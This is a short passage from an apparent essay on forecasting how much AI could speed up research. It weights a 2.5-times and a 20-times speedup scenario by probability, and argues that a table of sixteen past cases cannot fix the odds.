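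A forecaster who can't settle the question can weight each answer by its probability. If there is an 80% chance that AI stops where the older tools did, at a speedup of 2.5 times, and a 20% chance that it reaches 20 times, the average is 6 times, although the most likely outcome is still 2.5. If the chance of reaching 20 times is 50% instead, the average rises to about 11. The table of sixteen cases can't be used to determine that chance, because none of those programs could choose its own method across a whole subject.
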